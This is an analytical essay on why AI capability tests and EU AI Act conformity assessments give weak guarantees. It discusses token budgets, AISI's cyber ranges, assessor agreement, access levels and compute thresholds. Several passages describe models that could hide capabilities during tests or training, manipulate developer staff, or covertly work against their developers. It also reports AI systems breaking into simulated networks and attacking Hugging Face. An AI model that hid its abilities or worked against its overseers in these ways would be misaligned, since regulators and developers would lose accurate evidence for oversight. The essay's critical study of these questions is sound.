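In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models can do more when testers give them more computing power by letting them work for longer. Testers measure this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens,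 they had the same success rate on tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for safety. For example, The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped each run at 10 million could have repeated the test hundreds of times without a success, calculated an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, and been wrong about the same model with a larger budget.

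More computing power does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger compute budgets than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
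| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. Gains also varied a lot between models, which makes it hard for a provider to choose a fixed number of points to add for what its testers missed. The 10 points in the earlier invented example would have been too few for the average model on Humanity's Last Exam and far too many on HealthBench.

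Retrying also helped more when models got feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which added 9 points when the models weren't told whether their answers were right and 25 points when they were. An attacker usually gets this feedback from the attempt itself, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

Newer models generally reached higher scores with large token budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small to show what this year's can do. Scores that level off as the budget grows are some evidence of a limit, and AISI wants to use this to define the smallest budget that makes a test informative. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's short hacking tasks. They also warn that when scores level off, it may only show that more tokens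 don't help in that setup.

Tools and prompts can affect test results as much as the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. Outsiders therefore need to know what the testers tried. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found descriptions of elicitation methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers.

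### The Zero Energy network

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows how little a model's failure can reveal about its successors. AISI built the network, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive research, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to obtain an administrator's password hash (an encoded form of the password) from the research part of the network. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no deliberate route in.

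Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Both Astra models did original security research during their runs, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

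Chance cannot explain a difference this large. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above about 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures would put its rate below about 22%. That limit would still have been a weak guarantee, and a stronger one is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Testing a model that keeps failing would probably cost more, because each run would use its whole budget.

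The successes also have limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would be harder to misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, watching for attacks. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work in the simulation. A setup error let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The result proves that they could take over this network from that starting point, but not that they could get in from outside or avoid an alert defender.

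In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or human guidance might improve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

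### How long a negative result lasts

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, also shows a sharp change within one generation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

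A negative result can become outdated even sooner. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved a network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, including the version AISI had tested earlier. A certificate that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

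AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. These estimates rest on few models and few long tasks, but a regulator setting a date for the next test has little other evidence to use.

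Suppose a law sets its threshold at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and today's best model can do tasks that take 10 hours. Reaching the threshold would take two doublings, or 16 months at the November rate and a little over 9 at the February rate, so testing every six months would be frequent enough. But AISI measured both rates with small token budgets. For models released over the past year, it found the trend was about 60% steeper with large budgets. If large budgets also made the February rate 60% faster, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and models would reach the threshold just before the six-month test.

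These figures describe successive models. A result for one unchanged model should last longer, but what people connect to the model can change. In 2024, AISI listed events that should prompt new tests, such as connecting the model to new tools, offering customers a fine-tuning service, or discovering better elicitation methods. The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but some of the events AISI listed happen outside the provider's control.

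Once a capability exists, safeguards on the leading models delay its spread for only a limited time. In July 2026, AISI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so missing a dangerous capability in testing is more serious for such a model than for one its provider can still restrict.

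### Bounds that regulators could use

Defenders of capability testing accept most of this but reply that a bound can be useful without being certain. One way to get a better bound is to test something easier than the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. If the model can't help them pass, it is unlikely to get them through the laboratory work, though a pass proves little about whether it could.

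*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a model that might manipulate its developer's staff. Such a model would presumably need to plan ahead and understand what other people believe, so showing that it lacks one of these skills would be indirect evidence that it cannot manipulate them. The argument fails if the model can manipulate people without that skill, or if it underperforms on the easier test of the skill. The argument also cannot be made for a model that passes the skill tests, so it is most useful for weaker models, while regulators worry most about the strongest ones.

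Testers can also measure how well their methods work. Kaur recommends first trying them on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a team finds the capability in 90% of its campaigns against such a model, and wrongly reports it in 10% of campaigns against a model without it. One clean campaign against a new model then divides the odds that it has the capability by 9, and a second independent one divides them by 81 in total. If the odds were even at the start, the probability falls to about 1%. Such campaigns are far more informative than a few hundred fixed prompts. Kaur notes that developers often have such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate. If no model has yet shown a capability, testers have no reference model to calibrate against. Even when they have one, a new model may hide a capability that the reference model revealed.

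*Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that the case for safety is stronger if a capability does not appear even after testers train the model to show it. But a model that recognises the purpose of the training might hide its abilities during training too.

Forecasting can estimate rates of harmful behavior that are too low to measure by direct counting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolates from the pattern to the billions of queries a model may receive in use. This method uses more of the information in the test than a plain count, which treats a query that almost produced harm the same as a harmless one. It depends on future queries resembling past ones and on the test set including some of the riskier queries. An attacker who invents a new approach would break the first condition.

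A safety margin can also cover the time between tests, since developers cannot test constantly. Google DeepMind describes margins measured in additional computing power or in months. The reliability of a margin in months depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it, and AISI's prediction for Zero Energy proved wrong before the end of the year.

OpenAI's experience with the same model is more encouraging. In August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out its Critical level for hacking. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower High level. The Critical level includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In December, Astra did something close to this in AISI's simulation, though without active defenders. OpenAI had treated an unclear result as if the capability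 were present, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

That worked because the scores had risen far enough to cause doubt before anyone saw a complete attack. For the same reason, Google DeepMind wants tests to include intermediate milestones, so that testers can see a model approaching a threshold. Testers would get no warning from milestones if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly or if it hid its progress.

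## Would different assessors reach the same verdict?

A different assessor might have read OpenAI's preliminary results for GPT-6 Astra and left the model at the High level for hacking. In conformity assessment, such a disagreement could decide whether a product reaches the market. Researchers can measure how often assessors disagree by giving them the same cases and comparing their verdicts.

### Agreement beyond chance

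If two notified bodies assess the same 100 systems and each passes nearly all of them, they could agree on most verdicts by chance. The share of cases on which they agree is the obvious measure of consistency, but it can therefore overstate how consistent they are.

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 80 | 8 |
| First assessor fails | 7 | 5 |

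They agree on 85 systems. But the first passes 88% of systems and the second 87%. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass a system 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.56%, of the time and both fail it 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56%, of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 78.12% agreement. Cohen's kappa shows how far the assessors got from there towards perfect agreement:

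κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement here was low enough to matter to providers. The second assessor passed 7 of the 12 systems that the first failed, so a provider rejected by the first would have a better than even chance of passing with the second.

Kappa also depends on how many systems pass. If the assessors still disagreed on 15 systems but both passed 43 and both failed 42, kappa would be 0.70, so a regulator should also look at the full table. A sample of 100 systems gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about 0.05 to 0.58, and halving its width would take about 400 systems.

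*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system is released or complies with the law, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. Alpha is a related statistic that also handles more than two assessors and missing ratings. These minimums are conventions, but 0.31 is far below both.

Nobody can calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between assessors, for the AI Act's assessments until they begin. Even then, a system will normally need only one assessor, so regulators would have to send some systems to a second assessor to calculate it.

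### What studies of agreement have found

The existing evidence is about smaller judgements, such as whether an AI agent completed a task. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single language model acting as judge reached 0.567, and a panel of three models only 0.432. A program that searched the answers for expected text scored 0.049 against each person, barely better than chance. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same transcripts just because one used human readers and the other used automated scoring.

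People do not always agree either. In another study that Caban cites, three psychiatrists rated language models' answers to questions about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). In such cases, Caban advises accepting that nobody has specified the attribute well enough to measure it, and measurement theorists would say the same. Three assessors judging whether a chatbot's messages were manipulative could easily disagree in the same way.

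Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. He also had three language models repeat his classification. He and the models agreed well (0.834) on which statistic a paper reported, but much less (0.549) on whether the paper had used a suitable one correctly. Conformity assessors will probably also agree more on whether a provider has documented its tests than on whether its accuracy is "appropriate".

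Assessors who use the same automated test can all reach the same wrong verdict. Caban gives the example of a program that checks whether an answer about the capital of France contains "Paris". It would always mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct. On one airline-booking benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

Small choices in a test can also lead assessors to different results. When researchers used different language models to play the customer, the same agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points, so two assessors could differ by that much without either making a mistake.

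The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evaluation covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. It provides limited evidence about whether assessors would agree, because it covered only one model and each institute ran its own tests. Any difference in their results may come from the tests rather than the assessors.

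However, assessors who use different methods can catch dangers that a shared method would miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes asking outside teams to apply their own methods to a particular capability. Suppose each of two teams has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous ability. At least one will find it 91% of the time if their misses are independent, but only 70% of the time if they use the same method and always miss the same things. A regulator searching for hidden dangers may therefore want assessors to use different methods, even though a provider applying for a certificate can reasonably expect them to work alike.

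### Accreditation and payment

Notified bodies usually show their competence through accreditation, in which a national authority confirms that they meet an international standard. Different standards cover different skills, and Jacobs and colleagues used recommendations from the European association of accreditation bodies to work out which ones apply to assessors of high-risk AI.

| Standard | What it qualifies a body to assess | Where it applies |
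|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Products, services and processes, including organisational aspects | Annex VII of the AI Act and most procedures under product laws |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management systems | Some procedures under product laws, such as those for radio equipment, with extra requirements on product knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Products, by inspection, but not management systems | The final inspection of lifts, combined with a procedure under 17065 |

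Either of the last two standards alone would leave part of the assessment uncovered. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the extra requirements and the combination of procedures fill these gaps, and that the standards suit the AI Act well. But accreditation shows that an assessor is competent, and two competent assessors can still disagree about how many missed cases of eye disease are too many. Until harmonised standards provide methods for measuring accuracy, each assessor will have to use its own judgement.

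Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the providers they assess. A lenient assessor may attract more customers. Measuring agreement between assessors would not necessarily reveal leniency, because assessors who all depend on providers for income might all be lenient. Providers assess hiring tools and some other systems themselves, so those systems have no outside verdict to compare.

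### How much of the model an assessor can see

Two equally skilled assessors of a general-purpose model may reach different verdicts because one had better access to it. The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

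| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal activity and the probabilities of possible next words, and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
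| AL3 (white-box) | See all internal activity and control how further training adjusts the model | Comprehensive, such as full reports of internal tests | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which ones they choose. Testers with grey-box access can also train the model to reveal abilities it does not normally show. If a black-box assessor finds nothing and a grey-box assessor finds a dangerous ability, a regulator should accept the grey-box finding, because the black-box assessor missed the ability.

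The time available also affects what assessors find. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the Code's 20 business days. In a week, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

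Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several developers could accidentally pass on secrets. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and tools that keep the model on the developer's servers.

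A developer can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The European Commission, however, has legal powers to demand access.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, developers began to give some assessors much closer access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's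 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing the redacted material.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, so a reader who sees only favourable reports from them cannot tell whether Anthropic blocked others.

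ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Because the tasks mostly differ, readers of the four reports will have few chances to compare verdicts on the same question.

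Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, adds that the company can request publication delays.

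OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the agreements fall short of that. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

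METR now works in both companies on different terms. Any differences between its reports on them may come from the models or from what METR was able to see.

Four more companies are due to hire auditors soon. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's list of milestones includes no rule on who may redact or delay an auditor's findings. The milestones implement a White House accord that has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

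### Whether there are enough qualified assessors

Eastland also reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Microsoft's German subsidiary made a more careful objection in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025)). It argued that expert assessors "are few", that the science of evaluation is young, and that there is no settled way to establish whether an external test is valid.

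Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment only if a model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The final Code exempts "similarly safe" models and providers that search for evaluators without success, which roughly match Microsoft's first and third conditions. But a provider with plenty of expertise still has to use external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2024) calls for mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties.

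Some evidence supports Microsoft's concerns. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests few organisations can do this work. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a third researcher spent a total of six days on site investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

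Supporters of outside assessment can reply that an immature science is no reason to prefer internal tests, since a provider's own staff use the same methods and have more to gain from a pass. The shortage of assessors is a harder objection to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, so that each evaluation needs less negotiation, and a dedicated contact person at each developer. These would save existing assessors time but would not train new ones.

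## What regulators do where tests fall short

Regulators have to make decisions about AI systems now, whether or not there are enough qualified assessors. In response, the EU uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, classifies systems by purpose, and bans some uses. It has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, given the European Commission access to models, and required providers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

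These responses depend on tests to very different degrees. Once lawmakers ban a use, nobody has to measure how well it works. Regulators can use a compute threshold or a stated purpose to determine, without testing, which providers have duties, but those duties include tests. Postponement only delays those tests. Access and monitoring still involve measurement, though they can give regulators better evidence than a provider's own pre-sale report.

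### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, just over 10²⁵.

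A provider can calculate how much computing power training will take before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against records of computer use. Underperformance in tests does not lower the figure. These are advantages over a benchmark score, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means the same performance would need about a sixth of the computing power a year later.

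| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² |

The rate is uncertain, but the conclusion would hold even if efficiency only tripled each year. After two years, 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a ninth of the threshold, would be enough.

The threshold can also cover too many models. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that 10²⁵ might soon cover far more than the most advanced ones. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, but they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. They suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding criteria other than compute, or enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the most capable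 models. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, they have also publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

A higher threshold would exclude many unremarkable models but could also exclude some of the best. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not have reliably sorted these models by compute. He did not say whether any used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

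Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, so a threshold that follows the definition has to rise as those models use more compute. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is no safer because a better model exists, so a threshold meant to catch such models has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training efficiency improves sixfold a year, and a company trains a model two years from now with 5 × 10²³ operations. That model would be far under the current threshold, even though it would match a model trained today with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over it.

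Training compute also leaves out the computing power people use when they run a model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models could complete much longer hacking tasks with larger token budgets, but a larger budget would not change a model's legal status.

The Act partly remedies this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classified that way. Both routes require evidence about capability. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which providers to question first without testing every model, but it cannot establish that a model below the threshold is safe.

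### Classification by intended purpose

The Act classifies other AI systems mainly by what the provider says they are for. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026 but missed the date. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that a senior Commission official said more time was needed to provide legal certainty, and that member states were struggling to appoint enforcers. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June.

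The draft closes several ways of avoiding the high-risk tier. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, reports that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the tier, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider also cannot avoid the tier by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one AI agent reads CVs, another checks references and a third combines their findings into a ranking, the Commission would treat all three as one hiring system.

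According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a disclaimer or narrow description does not help a provider if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. The article adds that the guidelines will not be binding, even in their final form, unless the Court of Justice confirms them. The position on disclaimers is in some tension with the amended Article 25, which releases a provider from helping customers if it has clearly told them not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A court may have to decide how much such a statement counts when the provider knows that customers ignore it.

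A product's risk classification can depend on the consequences of failure as well as its stated purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its provider may describe it only as a way to save energy, but the draft treats it as a safety component because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Most smart-home devices stay outside the high-risk tier because their failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill. An engineer can usually tell from the design whether a failure would be dangerous, without measuring how often the software fails.

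The European Union's final amendment keeps the rule that software meant only for convenience or efficiency counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

The product route's weakest point is its reliance on older laws that were mostly written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues found that some dangerous products escape the high-risk tier because those laws do not require an outside assessment. Their clearest example is custom-made medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs to the highest risk class in EU medical law if a wrong decision could cause death. A notified body must normally assess such a device, but a custom-made one is exempt unless it is implantable.

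Suppose a company builds an AI tool to recommend treatment for one patient with a rare cancer. Medical law doesn't require an outside assessment of custom-made devices like this one, so the tool is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy don't apply. Medical law has other safeguards for custom-made devices, and each device affects few people. Still, Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI is particularly relevant to personalised medicine, and that the AI Act has no fallback for products that another law exempts. They consider this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

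They also object that a product's classification ignores the risk that AI adds. A product that was safe enough to need no outside assessment stays out of the tier even when the manufacturer puts a learning system in charge of a safety function. The EU's machinery law partly avoids this by requiring outside assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning and change their own behaviour. Most of the other product laws have no such rule.

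Another gap has narrowed since they wrote. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, and on a strict reading, their AI would then not have counted as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading. The Commission also rejects it in its draft, for toys and machinery, and under the amended Article 43 the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect whether the AI is classified as high-risk.

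Classifying a system by its purpose requires no tests, but it only postpones testing, since the provider of a high-risk system must then show that it is accurate enough. A mistake in classification is also harder to notice than a mistake in a test, because a provider that wrongly concludes its system is exempt never has to produce the accuracy figures that might reveal the mistake. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, but the amendment removed two items from the information it must register.

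### Banning a use whose measurement is doubtful

When regulators don't trust a measurement, their most direct response is to ban its use. The Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025. Mukundan and colleagues cite Recital 44 as evidence of lawmakers' doubts about the science. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. In measurement theory, these roughly mean that the systems may give inconsistent results, mistake something else for an emotion, and fail with people or in places unlike those where they were developed.

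As a second reason, the recital cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can rarely refuse to take part. Doubtful science alone did not lead to a general ban, so a shop can still buy a system that detects customers' moods from their faces, as long as the system meets the rules for high-risk biometrics.

The provider of the shop's system then has to give an accuracy figure, which is only as reliable as the labels it is measured against. Suppose people label 1,000 photographs of faces, and the system agrees with 950 of the labels. The provider can truthfully report 95% agreement. But if the labellers called every scowling person angry, including those who were only concentrating, the system will repeat their mistake.

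The ban also covers only inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It stops an employer from using a camera to judge whether staff are unhappy, but not from using software that judges their mood from the wording of their emails, although the scientific basis for that software may be no better.

Within its scope, the ban almost entirely removes the need to rely on tests. An inspector only has to find out whether an employer uses such a system and whether the exception for medical and safety uses applies. The drawback is that a system that really worked would be banned too. Good test results would not exempt it, so its provider would have to persuade lawmakers to change the Act.

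Not every ban has this advantage. The newest one, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, covers systems intended to generate such material, and those systems are easy to identify. But it also covers systems built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

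The provider of an ordinary image generator has to attack its own filters to show that its safeguards are adequate, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate. Even if 300 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean 10,000 illegal images in a million attempts by users. Unlike the ban on emotion inference, which applies regardless of test results, this part of the ban on intimate images depends on them.

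### Postponing the high-risk rules

The EU has also given itself more time. The July 2026 amendment delayed the rules for uses listed in Annex III by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by twelve months, to August 2028.

The European Union blamed the delay on late standards, missing common specifications and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. Starting on time would have raised costs more than lawmakers thought justified. The standards were supposed to contain the measurement methods, so without them providers would have had to prove accuracy and robustness with no agreed way of doing so. Lawmakers did not say, however, that AI systems are impossible to measure.

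More time does not necessarily produce assessment methods. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and most are still unfinished. According to the European Parliament's research service, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, whose providers rely on the Code of Practice instead. The Code does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

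The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin. Under the amended Article 111, their providers have to comply only if they later significantly change the design. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without an assessment.

A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without the assessment that a competitor needs for an identical tool launched in January 2028. The rule gives companies a reason to launch early. It may also discourage them from fixing a serious fault if the repair would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but tools for private employers have no such deadline.

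Supporters of the postponement can argue that an assessment without agreed methods would have been expensive and might have certified bad systems. A certificate based on a poor test can do more harm than no certificate, because buyers trust it. This argument is reasonable if standards bodies use the sixteen months to produce usable methods. Meanwhile, high-risk systems are in use without the tests or most of the Act's other protections for them, such as required human oversight. Lawmakers could have introduced some of those protections without waiting for a way to measure accuracy.

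### Access to the model

The EU has chosen to inspect general-purpose models more closely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what the European Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. The Commission's decision to request access must specify the kind of access, the technical conditions and a deadline. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run the model. It can also demand to be able to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is using it.

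The regulation allows at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, which is more than most outside evaluators get under voluntary agreements. The Commission can insist on what Charnock and colleagues call white-box access, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has to accept the access it offers. With white-box access, evaluators can train a model further, look for internal signs that it recognises a test, or disturb its parameters to expose hidden abilities.

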